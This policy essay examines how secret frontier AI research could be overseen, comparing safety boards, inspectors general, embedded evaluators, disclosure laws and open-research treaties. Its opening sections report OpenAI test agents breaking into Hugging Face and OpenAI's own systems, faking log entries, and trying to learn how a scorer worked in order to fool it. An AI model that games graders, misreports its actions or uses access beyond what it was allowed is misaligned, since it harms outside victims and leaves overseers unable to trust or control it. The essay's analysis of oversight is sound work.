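- **26 May:** Around this date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
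- **5 July:** After an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
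- **19 July:** An alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking the company's own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the break-in partly by chance. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility the next day, but it had taken a week from the end of the break-in to find out, and its findings depended on the victim's own records.

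Hugging Face also explained the attack first. By 28 July it had published a technical description that Willison (2026) called extremely detailed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. He was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had escaped. OpenAI's full report came out on 26 August. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), it left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents and included none of the code that Hugging Face had published.

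### What independent investigators added

OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company. They had about 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

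METR and OpenAI also disagree about the motive for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board, but they assumed an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check.

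If the agents had only wanted answers, OpenAI could fix much of the problem by hiding the answers better. But an agent that breaks into a company to make its cheating look legitimate might try to deceive any system that checks its work, including one meant to keep AI research safe.

The investigators also found that at least 7% of the records contained small-scale faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Without METR's findings, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

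The investigation was far from fully independent, though. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the published text. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. METR says nothing else important to its conclusions is missing. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

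The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation needs complete records, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and the ability to run the models involved. In August, METR had most of the records and spoke to nine researchers. It couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said its own staff could no longer access either, and its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Outsiders therefore still have only OpenAI's word that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour.

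Even so, the public learned a great deal from the investigation in four weeks. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

### Would a classified project have let them in?

A classified project couldn't have kept the break-in itself secret. Hugging Face would still have noticed it, and a private company that has signed no secrecy agreement is free to publish what it finds in its own systems. Hugging Face might even have identified the attacker, because its investigation turned up the address of an OpenAI server. But officials could have asked the company to keep quiet about that, and it might have agreed if it wanted their help repairing the damage.

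Outsiders would have found the rest much harder to learn. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI nine days after the company discovered its role. Investigators without clearances would have had to wait to get them, and even the expedited clearances in *AI 2027* can take two months. Once cleared, they could have reported to officials, but they couldn't have published the agents' messages or contradicted the project's account of the motive. OpenAI's staff wouldn't have been free to describe the incident at a public security conference, as they did on 5 August.

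Other Artifactory users might also have stayed at risk. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which makes the software, so that it could fix them for everyone. An intelligence agency might have preferred to keep them secret and use them for its own hacking.

A military project might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by testing its models on computers with no connection to the outside world. But the agents would still have tended to cheat and cover it up, and no outside victim would have raised the alarm. The 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems, for example, had no outside victim, and outsiders know about it only because the company chose to tell them.

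### Kokotajlo's case against building AGI in secret

Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a company close to artificial general intelligence to hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems, because they would fear public anger, rivals speeding up and a government order to stop. He thinks even entirely selfish leaders would tell the president, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president already keeping the secret would instead regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

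*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secrecy would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. They might have to choose, for instance, whether to retrain a model so that people could follow its reasoning, even if this caused a long delay and made the model perform much worse. They would consult very few outside experts, because each one could leak the secret.

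He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that its owners believe is aligned. His percentages for different kinds of failure add up to only 95% and don't match his own list, so they are best ignored. His argument depends only on the claim that a small group under pressure, with a strong interest in believing its work is safe, will overlook problems that a larger and more varied group would find. The seven missed weeks at OpenAI between late May and mid-July support that claim, even though OpenAI wasn't trying to hide anything from its own staff.

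Like other critics, Kokotajlo fears that the few people in control would abuse their power even if the AI turned out to be aligned. He imagines leaders asking the AI how to avoid prosecution for their earlier reckless decisions.

He wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, and outside scientists to be able to study them and criticise the case for their safety. He doesn't want companies to publish their model weights, because terrorists could use them. He estimates that this openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to alignment. That seems numerically possible, since only about ten people in OpenBrain's silo work on it, and 10,000 outsiders would be 1,000 times as many. But most of them would know the model less well and have less time for it, so the useful gain would be smaller.

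### What openness would give to rivals

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out what was happening whether or not Americans did. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

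That reply is more convincing about China than about other American companies, which don't have the Chinese government's spies. A company that learns which method produced a breakthrough can skip the methods that failed. Researchers with access to an unreleased model could also use its answers to train a competing one. And proof that a new capability exists helps a rival persuade investors to pay for the chips it needs to catch up.

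The damage from a disclosure depends on how close the race is. Suppose it saves a rival two months of research. If AI triples the disclosing company's research speed and the rival has no AI help, the company recovers the loss in one month. If AI speeds up both equally, the company never recovers the loss through research speed alone. The objection is therefore strongest when several companies are close together, as they were in 2026. But such companies also have fewer secrets to protect, because they have often found the same methods independently.

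If a rule bound every company, each would lose something to the others but also learn from them. The rule would still reduce the leader's advantage. Whether that is bad for safety depends on whether leaders use their advantage to be more cautious, and there is little evidence that they do.

Kokotajlo also points out that some information helps rivals much less than other information. A competitor learns little about how to build a model from a company's explanation of why it thinks its own model is safe. The reports on the Hugging Face attack partly support him, because they described the agents' behaviour in detail without revealing how to train similar ones. But an outsider would need the training details that OpenAI removed to find the cause, so safety and commercial secrecy do sometimes conflict.

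### When the state could compel access

METR got its findings in August because OpenAI invited it. A company that keeps its best model secret on its own initiative can refuse outside investigators, and a reporter or an academic can't force it to open its records. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the law to require investigations after severe incidents, with the kind of access that US crash investigators have.

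A government could demand the training data, the main model, and the messages in which staff decided not to stop the test in June, none of which METR had. It could also ask whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were good enough, a question the company had kept outside METR's scope. State involvement would then let at least some outsiders check more than they can under company secrecy.

In other dangerous industries, oversight often begins before a product reaches the market, according to a review by Stix and colleagues that covered biological agents, new chemicals, pesticides and several other products. Common features include risk assessments, limits on who inside an organisation may handle a substance, and duties to share safety information. Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, the word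 "deploy" could cover use inside a company, and some include it explicitly. In *AI 2027*, Britain loses its access because of a gap in the agreement, which a regulator using such a law could avoid.

Companies might accept some of this secrecy voluntarily. The report suggests a bargain in which a developer tells the government about its internal models in return for energy supplies and better security. Officials would probably know more as a result, but the bargain could also include a promise to tell nobody else.

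The benefit of inspection depends on whom the inspectors answer to and what they may publish. In *AI 2027*, dozens of officials know about Agent-2, but the president still has to take OpenBrain's word that its models are obedient. CAISSI's silence in 2026 shows that a public institute can test models without the public learning the results. Inspectors who can read everything but publish nothing might persuade officials to stop a dangerous test, but they couldn't warn the next company in Hugging Face's position unless those officials allowed it.

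## How could secret AI research still be overseen?

If the US government classified a company's AI research, the public could no longer follow it, but a safety board, inspectors general, members of Congress or scientists with clearances might still check it. The AI Futures Project would rather have governments agree to forbid most of the secrecy. Four questions help to compare the proposals:

- Who sees what?
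- How soon do they see it?
- Can they stop the work?
- Does the arrangement survive classification?

Speed matters because outside reviews go out of date faster as AI takes over the research.

### A board with a veto

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already merged AI development into one project and asks how to make that project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether a merger is likely or wise.

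Her central proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a large model with more computing power than before, or to use a new model for AI research. Board members would have the same access to data centres, documents and staff as the contractors on site.

The technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They would do this before and after the main training run, before internal deployment, and whenever they wanted to give the model more permissions. Each step would need a supermajority.

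A two-thirds voting rule alone could have changed the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. But a voting rule can't help members who are looking at false evidence, as they are later in that ending.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board to oversee secret AI research. It would combine the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access to secret sites with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to make binding rules. The Safety Board can enter weapons facilities, but the Energy Department may reject its advice. It has up to five experts, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The Commission regulates civilian reactors.

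Qualified board members may be hard to find. Many of the best-qualified people would already work for the project, and she cites a survey in which most of 111 AI experts hadn't heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. A president who disliked the board could also nominate loyalists or leave seats empty.

### Pauses, risk estimates and rivals

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rules, any technical staff member could halt a training run by telling one designated colleague. The colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt would have to justify it in writing within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, up to the board. The president could also order a halt.

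A spy could use this rule to sabotage the project, but without senior support, each attempt would delay it by only about an hour. The benefit could be much larger. If the rule also covered tests, one worried employee at OpenAI could have halted the hacking test that set off an alarm two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. It would have no say in whether to proceed, so it would have less reason to adjust its estimate to suit a decision. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody has a reliable way to make these estimates.

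She also wants the office that tracks rival countries to be separate from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious. In *AI 2027*, a two-month lead over China is one of the main arguments against a pause, so an error of a few months in that estimate could determine whether to pause.

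Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the research. She reasons that if work goes 30 times faster, people may need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. A limit is the most direct way to keep oversight from falling behind, but a government in a race is unlikely to accept one. She concedes that her rules would delay artificial general intelligence, because nobody yet knows how to write a watertight safety case for a much stronger model.

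### How dissent fared in 1945

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote a report opposing a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. They predicted that such an attack would start an arms race and make the United States lose the trust it needed for international control of the bomb. They proposed first demonstrating the weapon in a desert or on a barren island.

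Franck took the report to Washington, but it isn't clear whether Secretary of War Henry Stimson read it. A committee advising the president had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Its panel of four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, considered a demonstration and reported on 16 June that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, then wrote a petition to President Truman. The version of 17 July, which had 70 signatures, asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August. Truman was abroad and almost certainly did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

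Many scientists at the laboratory shared the petitioners' reservations. In a poll of 150 of them that July, only 15% favoured using the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. Secrecy kept the petitioners from taking their case to Congress or the newspapers, and the man whose project they were questioning controlled their route to the president.

Scientists had more success after the war. They campaigned publicly against a bill that they feared would leave the army in charge of atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. They also had new prestige and there was no war effort to delay, so openness doesn't explain all of the difference.

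Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them. Her model is a process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review a technical objection. The employee can stay anonymous by sending a representative, and can appeal. For emergencies, she suggests a system like the one US agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. That system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

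Such a channel would have let Szilard's petition bypass Groves. It might not have changed the decision, since the official panel disagreed with Szilard, but Truman could at least have read the opposing argument.

### Inspectors general and Congress

Federal inspectors general can read an agency's records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from whistleblowers. If the AI project ran on a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could probably examine it. The office reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets a version without the secret parts within 60 days. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the office has the technical skill for this work. She suggests a special inspector general for AI, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

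An inspector general can't order the project to stop. The defense secretary can block an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, although Congress must then be told. The president can also remove an inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A judge later found that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but didn't reinstate them.

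Congressional committees can question officials in closed session and cut off funding. The threat of losing government funding is weaker against AI companies than it was against the Manhattan Project, because the companies also get money from customers and investors. For the most sensitive military programmes, the defense secretary may brief only the leaders of the relevant committees, who can't share the details with an outside expert.

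Congress can also be slow. The Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating the CIA's interrogation programme in March 2009 and published a redacted summary in December 2014. The full report, more than 6,000 pages long, is still secret. The committee was investigating a programme that had ended, whereas an AI project would keep changing during the investigation.

### Outsiders with clearances

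Reviewers with security clearances could provide the expertise that Congress and the inspectors general lack. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers write a system card before deploying a model internally, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. These readers would learn about a model before it began to help build its successor, much earlier than customers would.

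One precedent for overseeing secret research is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have studied classified defence problems for the US government since 1960. Its members keep their university jobs, so they can give unwelcome advice without risking their livelihoods. But the government pays for the studies and picks most of the questions, and when the Pentagon ended JASON's main contract in 2019, another agency had to take over as sponsor.

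Whether cleared researchers count as an outside check depends largely on whom they report to. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the outside experts join the project. If they reported to a board or a committee of Congress instead, the project's managers couldn't simply overrule them. The government would also have to clear them in advance, because a two-month wait for clearance would be too long once research had sped up.

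Congress could give cleared reviewers of a classified AI project the right to publish their conclusions without the evidence, so that the public would at least learn if they disagreed with the project's managers. Under a similar arrangement at Anthropic, METR was able to state its conclusions about risk, disclose that the company had redacted evidence, and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers would have to take the reviewers' conclusions on trust, though, and officials might argue that even a one-line warning would reveal too much to rivals.

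### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators with employee-like access inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, gave a good reason for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before OpenAI had a finished model, so a test just before release couldn't have caught it.

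Anthropic has so far gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms from October. Six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can redact narrow categories of information, and METR can object to a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, has less access and needs permission to publish.

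Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can read this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports. One important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change course, while METR can only publish its objections.

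Publication can still be useful. In a separate review that began before this arrangement, METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" in the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. No one could have established this from the public version alone.

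OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines the tasks of each:

- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward).
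- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it finds.

OpenAI's pilots with outside evaluators are short and give them limited access. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce has six weeks for its review (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo may tell the public what limits OpenAI placed on its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, since OpenAI gives each group what it needs for one agreed task, while an employee can follow a suspicion from one team to the next.

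Evaluators also need staff who will talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October, officially for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, Anthropic's other partner, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The White House accord the companies signed in September mentions outside auditors but doesn't require anyone to admit them.

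Embedded evaluation would continue after the research was classified only if officials wanted it to, because they would decide who could enter the building and what METR could publish. Anthropic could ask for an exception in its government contract but couldn't grant one itself.

### What must companies disclose?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal deployment directly. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also summarize their assessments of those risks for the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar but gives developers only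 72 hours to report incidents.

*AI 2027* came out before California passed this law. If OpenBrain were subject to it, the company would have to send the state a summary of Agent-2's risks around April 2027, when only a few hundred people are supposed to know what the model can do. The public wouldn't see the summary, because the state's public records law doesn't cover it. California also couldn't order OpenBrain to stop its research.

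California's law lets companies redact their published documents to protect national security, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Since a contract is the government's easiest way to impose secrecy, a single clause could require a company to keep a model secret and also remove its duty to tell California about it. Even without the contract exception, no state measure, including Illinois's SB 315, could override a valid federal secrecy law.

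IFP wants Congress to pass a national law on automated AI research that would cover risk management, incident reports and whistleblowers. Congress could write the law to include classified work, for example by requiring that secret reports go to its own committees.

### Whistleblowers and classified facts

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to handle serious safety risks if they report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or private evaluators such as METR. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would forbid companies from punishing staff who report AI dangers to regulators or Congress, and from using contracts to waive that protection.

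Once officials classify the facts, an employee can no longer take them to a state attorney general who isn't cleared to receive them. Grassley's bill would help an employee who went to an inspector general or a congressional committee instead, but it wouldn't legalize publishing a classified memo.

Hastings-Woodhouse identifies gaps in current whistleblower protections. The government's whistleblower office calls it "untested" whether the law covers people who use official dissent channels. To be protected, contractors have to report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show when experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The main law for contractors also excludes work for intelligence agencies, where separate protections give employees no clear right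 to sue.

A complaint can also get stuck, as Szilard's petition did. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress. The congressional intelligence committees learned of the complaint only because the inspector general told them it existed, and they received it about six weeks after it was filed. In 2026 the holder of that post also chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so a complaint about a secret AI project could go to someone who helps direct AI policy.

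### Plan A and total research transparency

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, rejects most of this secrecy. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI development, so that both could take time over safety without fearing that the other was racing ahead. Each would let the other see its AI research. If one side disliked something it saw, the two would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

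A METR employee defends "total research transparency" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The idea is roughly that anyone in the world could see whatever an AI company's researchers can see, such as training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights would stay inaccessible even to the researchers, and customer data would stay private.

The employee had just spent months reviewing several AI companies and found that evaluators can miss what they don't know to ask about. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, and they couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. For months only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and one evaluator spent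 three weeks hiding his work from his own manager. When other researchers finally saw the findings, they raised points that the group had missed.

Openness would also make rules easier to enforce. Many companies say they avoid putting too much training pressure on a model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to hide what it is doing. Several have admitted applying such pressure by accident. Under Plan A, outsiders could check the training code, and the most expert of them would be competitors with a strong incentive to report violations. Openness would also make it much harder for a company to train a model to be secretly loyal to its owners.

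Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to build.

### Hidden projects and leaked methods

China or the United States could open one project to the world and run another in secret. The secret project could use everything the open one published, so the agreement would need unusually good inspections. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a forbidden computation in a data centre leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a permitted one.

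The usual answer is that governments can track chips and electricity. Engineers might also build in controls that prevent chips from working without a licence or from linking up in large numbers. A RAND study judged such controls possible, but several years away. IFP proposes building a fully verifiable data centre to test the methods, and using the existing talks with China to prepare for them. American and Soviet scientists cooperated in this way in 1988, when they jointly tested seismic equipment for checking a limit on underground nuclear tests.

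Whether that is enough depends on how slow the agreed pace is. Suppose a hidden project has 5% as many chips as the open one. If chips limit the speed of research, the hidden project needs 20 months for experiments that the open project could finish in one. It is a small threat while the open project runs at full speed, but if both countries pause their open work for several years, the hidden project has time to overtake it. An agreement to slow research therefore needs better verification than an agreement to conduct it openly.

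The other main objection is that published methods would help terrorists and small states, which wouldn't sign the agreement. Locking up the weights gives only partial protection, because anyone with the methods and enough chips can train a new model. If the cost of training a model halves every year, one that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in ten years, and open research could make the cost fall faster. Supporters can answer that governments would control large groups of chips and could use the time to build defences. That answer holds for a few years but gets weaker as training gets cheaper. There is a good case for exempting dangerous skills, such as designing pathogens, from total transparency.

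Plan A is incompatible with classifying AI research, but it might be harder to abandon than a domestic rule. If an American president began to hide research that a treaty required him to share, China would have strong reasons to notice and object. No foreign government would have similar reasons to object if he bypassed a domestic board.

The table assumes that each mechanism works as its supporters intend.

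| Mechanism | Who sees what | How soon | Can they stop the work? | Does it survive classification? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety board | A few experts see everything | Before each major step | Yes | Yes, if Congress creates it by law |
| Staff pauses and dissent | Staff see their own work | At once | Yes, but briefly | Yes, if managers can't punish them |
| Inspectors general | Auditors see the project's records | Months | No | Yes, but officials can block or dismiss them |
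| Congressional committees | Some members see what officials show them | Months or years | Only by law or by cutting funds | Yes, but with few members |
| Cleared outside researchers | Experts see what their terms allow | Days or weeks, if already cleared | No, unless the board acts on their advice | Yes, but they can't publish the evidence |
| Embedded evaluators | METR sees most of Anthropic's research, others see less | During development | No | Only with officials' consent |
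| State disclosure laws | State officials see summaries | Up to three months, or days for incidents | No | Mostly not |
| Whistleblower laws | Investigators see what an employee brings them | Whenever someone dares | No | Only through official channels |
| Plan A | Everyone sees the research but not the weights | At once | Yes, if both governments agree | No, it replaces classification |
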